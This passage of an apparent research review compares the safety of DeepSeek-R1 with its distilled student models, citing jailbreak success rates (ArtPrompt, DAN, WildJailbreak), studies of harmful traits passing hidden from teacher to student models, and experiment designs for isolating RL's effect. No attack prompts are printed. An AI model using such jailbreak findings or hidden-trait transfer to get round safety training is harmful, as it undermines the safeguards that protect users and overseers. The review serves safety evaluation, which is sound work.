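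Another possible explanation is that the shared training samples drew all the distilled models toward a similar way of answering. The six instruct models scored between 60% and 89% on this measure, while the distilled models all scored between 69% and 79%. A shared way of answering would raise the scores of models whose instruct counterparts scored low and lower the scores of those whose counterparts scored high, regardless of language.

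An easy first test would be to translate the questions into English and run the distilled 8B model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them. A gain of the same size in English would count against the Chinese explanation. Evaluators could also score Llama-3.1-8B, the base model that the distilled model was actually trained from, by comparing the probabilities it gives to each multiple-choice option.

A stronger test would be to fine-tune two copies of that checkpoint, one on mixed Chinese and English samples and the other on the same samples translated entirely into English. If Chinese text caused the gain, the copy trained on it should do better than the other copy on the Chinese questions but not on the English ones.

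### Compliance and usefulness

A larger model may refuse harmful requests more often but also give more dangerous answers when it complies. A single safety rate can't separate these effects. Suppose a small distilled model complies with 80% of harmful requests and a tenth of its answers would work, while a large one complies with 50% and half of its answers would work. The large model would have the better safety rate but would give working help with 25% of requests, compared with 8% for the small one.

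The phishing conversations showed such a difference in usefulness between R1 and the 70B student. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues graded how useful the students' answers were, so their results don't show how usefulness changes from 1.5B to 32B.

The two studies may rank the smallest student so differently partly because they used different judges. Llama Guard marked 81% of the student's StrongREJECT responses as unsafe, including any with harmful reasoning. HarmBench's classifier, which checks whether an attack succeeded, counted 34% of the student's responses to plain requests as successful attacks. Llama Guard could mark a confused attempt to help as unsafe while HarmBench's classifier counts it as a failed attack. The studies also used different requests, so the difference in judges is only a possible explanation.

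Copyright is a clearer example of inability that looks like safety. HarmBench counts a copyright violation only if the response reproduces the protected text. The 1.5B student did this in about 1% of cases, and the larger students in Wu and colleagues' study never did. They may have refused, or they may not remember the text well enough to copy it. R1 does write out song lyrics.

Disguised requests can distort a weak model's score in either direction.

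| What the model understands | Likely response | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Not the hidden request | Answers something else | Safe |
| The task, but not that it is harmful | Complies | Unsafe |
| The task and the harm | Refuses or complies | Depends on its safety behavior |

ArtPrompt, which hides words in ASCII art, succeeded against the 8B distilled model 27% of the time, 14 percentage points less often than plain requests. Hiding words shouldn't make a model more careful, so the model probably failed to read many of the pictures. Among the distilled Qwen models, ArtPrompt's success rate rose steadily with size, which would make sense if larger models read the pictures better.

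A model can also fail to detect the harmful purpose of a story or role-play, and then give help that it would refuse if asked directly. Small distilled models may be more prone to this. The 1.5B model identified only 54% of risks in the Chinese multiple-choice test, compared with 82% for the 14B. But even the 1.5B detects harm almost perfectly in direct requests in English.

Evaluators can check for both problems by sending harmless requests in the same disguise. If a student can't handle a disguised request for a bread recipe, its failure to answer a harmful request in that disguise isn't evidence of caution. Evaluators could also ask the student to restate each harmful request, which would show whether it understood what the user wanted.

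### Tracing unsafe answers to the base model

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* tries to trace a distilled model's unsafe answers to the model it started from. In it, Pathmanathan and Huang used seven reasoning models, mostly R1-Distill models, as teachers to write safety reasoning for harmful and harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned six small instruct models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on that reasoning.

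The resulting models were inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had received an unsafe answer on a single try received mostly safe ones. To find out what set the unsafe answers apart, the researchers compared each fine-tuned model with its own base. For a prompt and response of $L$ tokens, they calculated

$$\overline{D}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot\mid t_{<l})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid t_{<l})\big),$$

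where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. Unsafe responses had lower averages, so the two models agreed more closely on them. The models' internal activations at the last token showed the same pattern more clearly.

The researchers then used this to pick, from the eight responses, the one on which the tuned model's activations were least like the base model's. The table shows the relative reduction in attack success rate compared with sampling a single response. A negative figure means attacks succeeded more often. DAN is a set of jailbreak prompts.

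| Models and method of choice | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, random choice | −1.5% | 0.3% | −2.6% |
| Distilled, by token probabilities | 19.1% | 17.0% | 31.9% |
| Distilled, by activations | 28.2% | 31.3% | 35.4% |
| Distilled and then RL, by activations | 21.9% | 35.3% | 48.0% |
| Ordinary instruct models, by activations | 0.8% | −0.5% | 2.3% |

Choosing by activations lowered scores on two general tests by 8% and 11%, while choosing by token probabilities lowered them by 30% or more. The near-zero results for ordinary instruct models suggest that the pattern is specific to models that learned reasoning through distillation.

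This is good evidence that unsafe answers resemble the base model's behavior more than safe ones do, at least in models distilled on safety data. It is weaker evidence that the base model causes the unsafe answers. Fine-tuning taught these models to reason about safety and refuse, so one would expect them to differ most from their base models when they refuse.

DeepSeek's students learned mostly from math and code, so the pattern could be reversed for them. If long problem-solving reasoning leads a student to comply with harmful requests, its unsafe answers might be the ones that differ most from its starting checkpoint's answers. Anyone could test this, because all six students and their starting checkpoints are public. The 70B would be the best place to start, since its checkpoint can already refuse harmful requests.

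The base model also affects what a model gains or loses from distillation. Pathmanathan and Huang found that the same teacher improved some students' safety much more than others'. Li and colleagues found that R1-type distillation helped Qwen2.5-32B resist attacks that add misleading reasoning to the end of the prompt. Distillation barely helped Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B against these attacks, and it made the 70B Llama much more vulnerable to them.

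### Whether traits pass more easily between models with the same base

A student might also pick up traits that aren't visible in its training text. Cloud and colleagues made a teacher model favor an animal and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained only on the numbers came to favor the same animal. They call this subliminal learning, and they found little sign of it when teacher and student had different base models. Their explanation is that when both start from the same weights, learning to imitate the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a similar direction to the teacher's.

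*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much the teacher and student models need to have in common, using small Pythia and OLMo models. It counted a run as a transfer if the student gave the animal a higher probability than any comparison student trained on ordinary numbers did.

| Teacher and student | Runs with transfer | Median gain in those runs |
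|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer could therefore happen without a shared base, but a shared base made it far more common and usually much stronger. This advantage was less consistent when the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, a method DeepSeek did not use for its distilled models.

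Most experiments with larger models also found little or no transfer between model families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen and a Llama student on one million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named cats as its favorite in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student became better at counting letters after training on a Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student from NVIDIA's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

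Harmful traits can spread this way too. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to give harmful advice, then used them as teachers on harmless prompts. Student models that started from the same base model as their teacher picked up some of the harmful behavior. The experiment didn't include students with a different base model.

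The effect may also depend on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect disappeared when training updated all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA, and that it never appeared in Llama 3.1. Tang and colleagues did find it with full updates, but in a model of only 160 million parameters. DeepSeek doesn't mention LoRA in its account of the students' training, so it probably updated all of their parameters.

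Hidden transfer is unlikely to explain much of the students' safety behavior, because none of them shares a base with R1. Habits that are visible in the text can transfer without a shared base. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary language, and DeepSeek's samples contain a lot of ordinary language. The Llama 8B and Qwen 7B students also respond similarly to the same opening sentences, despite their different bases.

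R1 does share a base with the checkpoint that wrote the reasoning samples, since both were trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base. If that checkpoint had hidden traits, they would have passed more easily to R1 than to any of the six distilled models.

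## Separating the effect of reinforcement learning

R1 had RL and the distilled models didn't, but they differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of RL. Testing these seven models therefore can't show whether RL makes a model more deceptive or more willing to help with harm.

### The argument from imitation

Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

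1. The students learned to reason from text that an RL-trained model wrote.
2. Imitating text passes on the behavior visible in it, but not the objective that produced the behavior. DeepSeek never scored a student's own outputs.
3. R1 and the students don't differ in any other way that affects the trait in question.
4. So if R1 has a trait that the students lack, the RL objective produced it.

The argument is valid but has a false premise, because reinforcement learning is not the only difference between R1 and its distilled models. R1 also has a different base model and is far larger than any of them, so a distilled model may lack a trait such as sustained deception only because it is not capable enough to show it.

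R1's final safety stage is a bigger problem because it also used RL. If rewarding correct answers made R1 more willing to comply with harmful requests, the safety reward would have counteracted that, and testing the finished model measures only the combined effect. R1 does better than the distilled models on plain harmful requests, but reasoning RL could still have made it less safe.

Only DeepSeek's second RL stage trained R1 on its own outputs. DeepSeek restarted from DeepSeek-V3-Base after the first stage, so R1 learned the results of that stage by imitation, as the distilled models did. Even if R1 and the distilled models had the same base and size, comparing them would test only the second stage, not RL in general.

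The second stage seems to have changed R1's handling of ordinary requests more than its mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that scores rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, two tests in which a language model judges answers to general requests. On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, the score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The paper's table of these scores for every training stage has no safety scores.

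R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of RL because V3 also went through SFT and then RL. R1 gave more unsafe responses than V3 in DeepSeek's own test, but this doesn't show whether RL caused the difference.

The argument also does not account for any effect of RL that models can learn by imitation. If RL made the checkpoint that generated the reasoning samples more compliant, both R1 and the students could have learned this compliance from those samples. The comparison would then show no gap, so the lack of a gap is not evidence that RL is harmless.

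### A comparison that would isolate RL

A fair test needs one base model and four versions of it:

- the base model itself
- a copy trained by RL
- a fresh copy trained by SFT on the RL model's outputs
- another fresh copy trained by SFT on the base model's own outputs.

All the training would use the same prompts. If $S$ is a model's safety rate, the total effect of RL splits into three parts:

$$S_{\text{RL}}-S_{\text{base}}=(S_{\text{RL}}-S_{\text{imitation}})+(S_{\text{imitation}}-S_{\text{self}})+(S_{\text{self}}-S_{\text{base}}).$$

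The difference between the RL model and its imitator is what fine-tuning on the RL model's outputs did not transfer. The difference between the two fine-tuned copies is what it did transfer, and the remainder is the effect of SFT alone.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) used this design to measure accuracy in mathematics in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is also the starting checkpoint of the smallest student, and Qwen2.5-3B. They used a published RL version of the smaller model, Oat-Zero, and trained the RL version of the 3B model themselves. To build the fine-tuning sets, they sampled 256 responses to each of 7,500 training problems and kept up to eight correct ones per problem. The table shows accuracy on 500 test problems.

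| Version | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62.6% | 54.9% |
| Base after SFT on its own correct answers | 63.4% | 58.7% |
| RL model | 74.8% | 63.6% |
| Base after SFT on the RL model's correct answers | 74.2% | 64.5% |

Imitation reproduced 11.6 of the 12.2 points that RL added to the 1.5B model, and slightly more than the whole gain for the 3B model. The remaining differences are too small to distinguish from chance, and smaller than the variation in the paper's own figures, which elsewhere put the 1.5B base model at 60.6%. On this measure, the RL objective had no detectable effect beyond what imitating the outputs reproduced.

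Imitation can also produce the side effects of RL. Of the 18 test problems that the 1.5B base model solved only one to four times in 256 attempts, the RL model no longer solved three. Kim and colleagues explain that easier problems have more influence on RL, because a problem on which every attempt fails adds nothing to the update. But a copy of the base model that they trained only by SFT, on solutions from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, no longer solved seven of the same 18.

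These results may not apply to safety, because the test problems resembled the training problems, whereas harmful requests look nothing like them. A model trained with SFT could match the RL model in mathematics and still respond differently to a request for a weapon. Filtering the training data could also affect safety, since SFT used only correct answers while the RL model also learned from wrong ones.

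Still, repeating the design to test safety would take few resources, because the base model, Oat-Zero and the 1.5B student are all public and share a starting checkpoint. An evaluator would have to make the two SFT copies and run all five models on the same harmful requests. A base model may not answer such requests sensibly, so the evaluator would need to count evasive or garbled responses separately.

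### Model sets that come close

Several published models share a starting checkpoint with a student or were trained from one.

| Starting checkpoint | Student | RL model | What prevents a clean comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | The student copied a much larger model, and DeepSeek hasn't released the RL model |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DAPO-32B | The student copied a much larger model, and the RL covered only mathematics |
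| Probably Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B | QwQ had several training stages with unpublished data |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Oat-Zero-7B | The student copied a much larger model, and the RL covered only mathematics |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | The starting checkpoint itself | DeepCoder-14B | The pair shows RL after distillation, not instead of it |

DeepSeek itself made the closest thing to a matched pair. It trained Qwen2.5-32B directly by RL and compared the result, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, with the 32B student on reasoning benchmarks, where the student did better. This comparison helps developers choose how to make a small reasoning model, but it does not isolate the effect of RL. The student learned from a model with 671 billion parameters, while Qwen2.5-32B-Zero learned from its own attempts, so the two differ in the knowledge available to them as well as in the training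 objective.

This difference in knowledge may be substantial. Kim and colleagues gave models 256 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem. The 1.5B student solved 21 of the 30 problems (70.0%) at least once, and its base model solved 17 (56.7%). The copy trained on QwQ-32B's solutions, which covered only problems the base model could already sometimes solve, gained no lasting advantage over the base model as the number of attempts grew. The team concludes that DeepSeek's samples taught the student new mathematics as well as a style of reasoning, and calls comparisons between RL and this kind of distillation "apples-to-oranges". The same caution applies to safety, since a student could also have learned refusals, or knowledge useful for harm, from its larger teacher.

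*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested three of the RL models in the table, DAPO-32B, Oat-Zero-7B and DeepCoder-14B, all released by other teams. The study covered mathematics, programming and visual problems but not safety. The RL models were more accurate than their starting checkpoints on a single attempt, but the starting checkpoints solved more problems when given many attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL made existing solutions more frequent and didn't create new ones.

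Kim and colleagues disagree in part. They reason that if RL only made the base model give some of its existing answers more often, training the base model on its own correct answers should help about as much as training it on the RL model's correct answers. For the 1.5B model, training on its own answers gained 0.8 points, while training on the RL model's gained 11.6. They infer that RL produced better responses than any the base model was likely to write.

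The disagreement matters for a trait that seems to exist only in R1. RL might have created the trait, or it might have made a rare behavior common, and a handful of samples can't tell these apart. A behavior that occurs in a fraction $p$ of responses shows up at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model shows a trait in 1% of its responses, five attempts would reveal it only about 5% of the time, and 256 attempts about 92% of the time. Anyone who says that a student or a base model lacks a trait should therefore report how many responses they sampled.

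### Refusals after distillation and after RL

*Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) appears to offer the best evidence of a difference between the two training routes. GPT-4o judged how often each model's final answer refused plain harmful requests from StrongREJECT and jailbreaks from WildJailbreak.

| Model | Training route | StrongREJECT refusals | WildJailbreak refusals |
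|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Ordinary chat model | 95.0% | 13.3% |
| OpenThinker-32B | SFT from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 46.0% | 5.8% |
| s1.1-32B | SFT from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 49.4% | 4.9% |
| QwQ-32B | Large-scale RL | 95.0% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Ordinary chat model | 95.6% | 19.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | SFT from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 89.2% | 28.3% |

Among the 32B models, SFT on reasoning removed about half of the refusals, while the RL model, QwQ-32B, refused as often as the chat model. Zhao and colleagues list no source model for QwQ-32B, so its 95.0% can't be compared with a score from before RL, and the results don't establish that RL preserves safety while distillation destroys it. Alibaba has said that QwQ's training ended with an RL stage for general abilities, including alignment with human preferences. QwQ may refuse because of that stage,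 or because of data from earlier in its training. The paper also lists R1 among its models but reports no safety scores for it.

The 70B student also suggests that the training route doesn't by itself determine how often a model refuses. It had SFT alone, yet it lost only 6.5 points on plain requests, compared with 46 to 49 points for the two 32B models. A reasoning model can keep most of its refusals after SFT, and a model with extensive RL can refuse as often as a chat model.

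The SFT models in this table do have the right baselines, because each started from the instruct model listed. The 70B pair can therefore be used to measure a different effect, that of distillation. On WildJailbreak, the student refused 8.8 points more often than its starting checkpoint, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points if the test had 2,000 prompts, judging by the percentages. Zhou and colleagues, using another set of prompts, had also found the student somewhat better than Llama 3.3 at resisting jailbreaks.

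Zhao and colleagues also made the models skip their reasoning. The 70B distilled model then refused 89.1% of jailbreaks, up from 28.3%, and QwQ-32B refused 59.7%, up from 10.7%. Part of the distilled models' vulnerability to jailbreaks therefore seems to come with long reasoning, whether a model learned it by imitation or by RL. The effect isn't uniform, though. OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B refused only 9.4% and 11.2% of the jailbreaks without reasoning.

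### Toxicity and stereotyping

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* labels reasoning models as SFT, distillation or GRPO (the RL algorithm that DeepSeek used) and compares each group with instruct models. It finds that the distilled models' average toxicity score was close to that of the instruct models (20.3 compared with 17.7, on a scale of 0 to 100). However, the distilled models gave stereotyped responses to 10.5% of neutral prompts, compared with 4.9% for the instruct models.

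Both averages hide large differences between the students. The baselines here are instruct siblings, not starting checkpoints.

| Student | Toxicity, sibling | Toxicity, student | Stereotyping, sibling | Stereotyping, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 11.9 | 23.3 | 16% | 39% |
| Qwen-7B | 32.6 | 15.7 | 2% | 2% |
| Llama-8B | 8.1 | 19.7 | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen-14B | 27.4 | 22.4 | 0% | 0% |

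Two students were much more toxic than their siblings and the other two were less toxic, so average toxicity was nearly the same for students and siblings. Almost all of the difference in stereotyping came from the 1.5B student. But when a jailbreak prompt invited offensive language without naming a group, all four students gave more stereotyped responses than their siblings, by 19 points for the 1.5B and 1 to 4 points for the others.

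The study reports the largest rise in stereotyping for the GRPO group, at 14.4% on neutral prompts. That figure is the average of three models with rates of 43.0%, 0.2% and 0.0%. The model at 43.0% is DeepScaleR-1.5B, which its developers trained by RL from the 1.5B student. The student's rate was already 39%, but the study uses Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the baseline for DeepScaleR, so it attributes to RL a rise when most of it came before this RL began.

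The 1.5B student and DeepScaleR form a matched pair before and after RL, as do the 14B student and DeepCoder-14B. The table uses the study's scores for all four models.

| Measure | 1.5B student | DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14B student | DeepCoder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral prompt | 23.3 | 23.6 | 22.4 | – |
| Stereotyping, neutral prompt | 39.0% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Stereotyping, jailbreak naming a group | 23.0% | 19.7% | 54.0% | 57.0% |
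| Stereotyping, jailbreak naming no group | 25.0% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Personal data leaked in a privacy attack | 40.0% | 50.5% | – | – |

Toxicity barely changed after RL, and stereotyping changed by at most 4 points, rising in some cases and falling in others. The study reports the students' stereotyping rates only as whole numbers, possibly because the samples were small, so these changes are weak evidence of any effect. The increase in leaked data is larger and probably real, though it comes from one pair of models.

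This is the closest available evidence on how reasoning RL affects a distilled model, and it suggests that RL on mathematics or code leaves toxicity and stereotyping mostly unchanged. It doesn't cover refusals of harmful requests, where R1's lead over its distilled models is largest, and these RL runs didn't include a safety reward like R1's.

The study's group labels also don't reliably indicate how the models were trained. Its SFT group consists of s1.1 models, which learned to imitate R1's reasoning with the same training objective as DeepSeek's distilled models. Yet their average toxicity was 41.9, almost 22 points higher than the distillation group's, while the distillation and GRPO groups differ by 11 points. Differences in data and starting models can evidently outweigh the difference between imitation and RL.

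The study's most striking safety result is a fall from 80% to 20% between instruct and distilled models on one set of harmful prompts, but the study doesn't break this result down by model. It also compares the distilled models with sibling instruct models rather than with the models they were trained from, so it can't show how much safety distillation removed.

### One gap, opposite effects

Suppose R1 responds safely to 80% of harmful requests and a student to 50%. (All the safety rates in this example are invented.) Two unreleased models would divide the 30-point gap between them. One is Dev3, which has R1's base model and size and had SFT on the same samples as the student, but no RL of its own. The other is the checkpoint after the first 1,300 steps of R1's second RL stage, before DeepSeek apparently added the safety reward. If $S$ is again the safety rate, then

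$$S_{\text{R1}}-S_{\text{student}}=(S_{\text{Dev3}}-S_{\text{student}})+(S_{1300}-S_{\text{Dev3}})+(S_{\text{R1}}-S_{1300}).$$

The terms stand for the effect of base model and size, the effect of reasoning RL, and the effect of the last 400 steps. The equation holds whatever the rates are, so the gap alone can't determine any of the three.

| Invented safety rates | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
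| Student | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Dev3 | 55% | 75% | 90% |
| After 1,300 steps of reasoning RL | 65% | 55% | 60% |
| R1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Effect of base model and size | +5 | +25 | +40 |
| Effect of reasoning RL | +10 | −20 | −30 |
| Effect of the last 400 steps | +15 | +25 | +20 |
| Total effect of R1's own RL | +25 | +5 | −10 |

In case A, both parts of the RL made R1 safer. In case B, reasoning RL made the model much less safe, but the last 400 steps more than reversed that loss. In case C, RL as a whole made R1 less safe, but R1 was still much safer than the student because of its larger and different base model. An evaluator who tested only R1 and the student would get the same two numbers in all three cases. Running one set of harmful requests on Dev3 and the 1,300-step checkpoint would distinguish the cases, but only DeepSeek can run that test.
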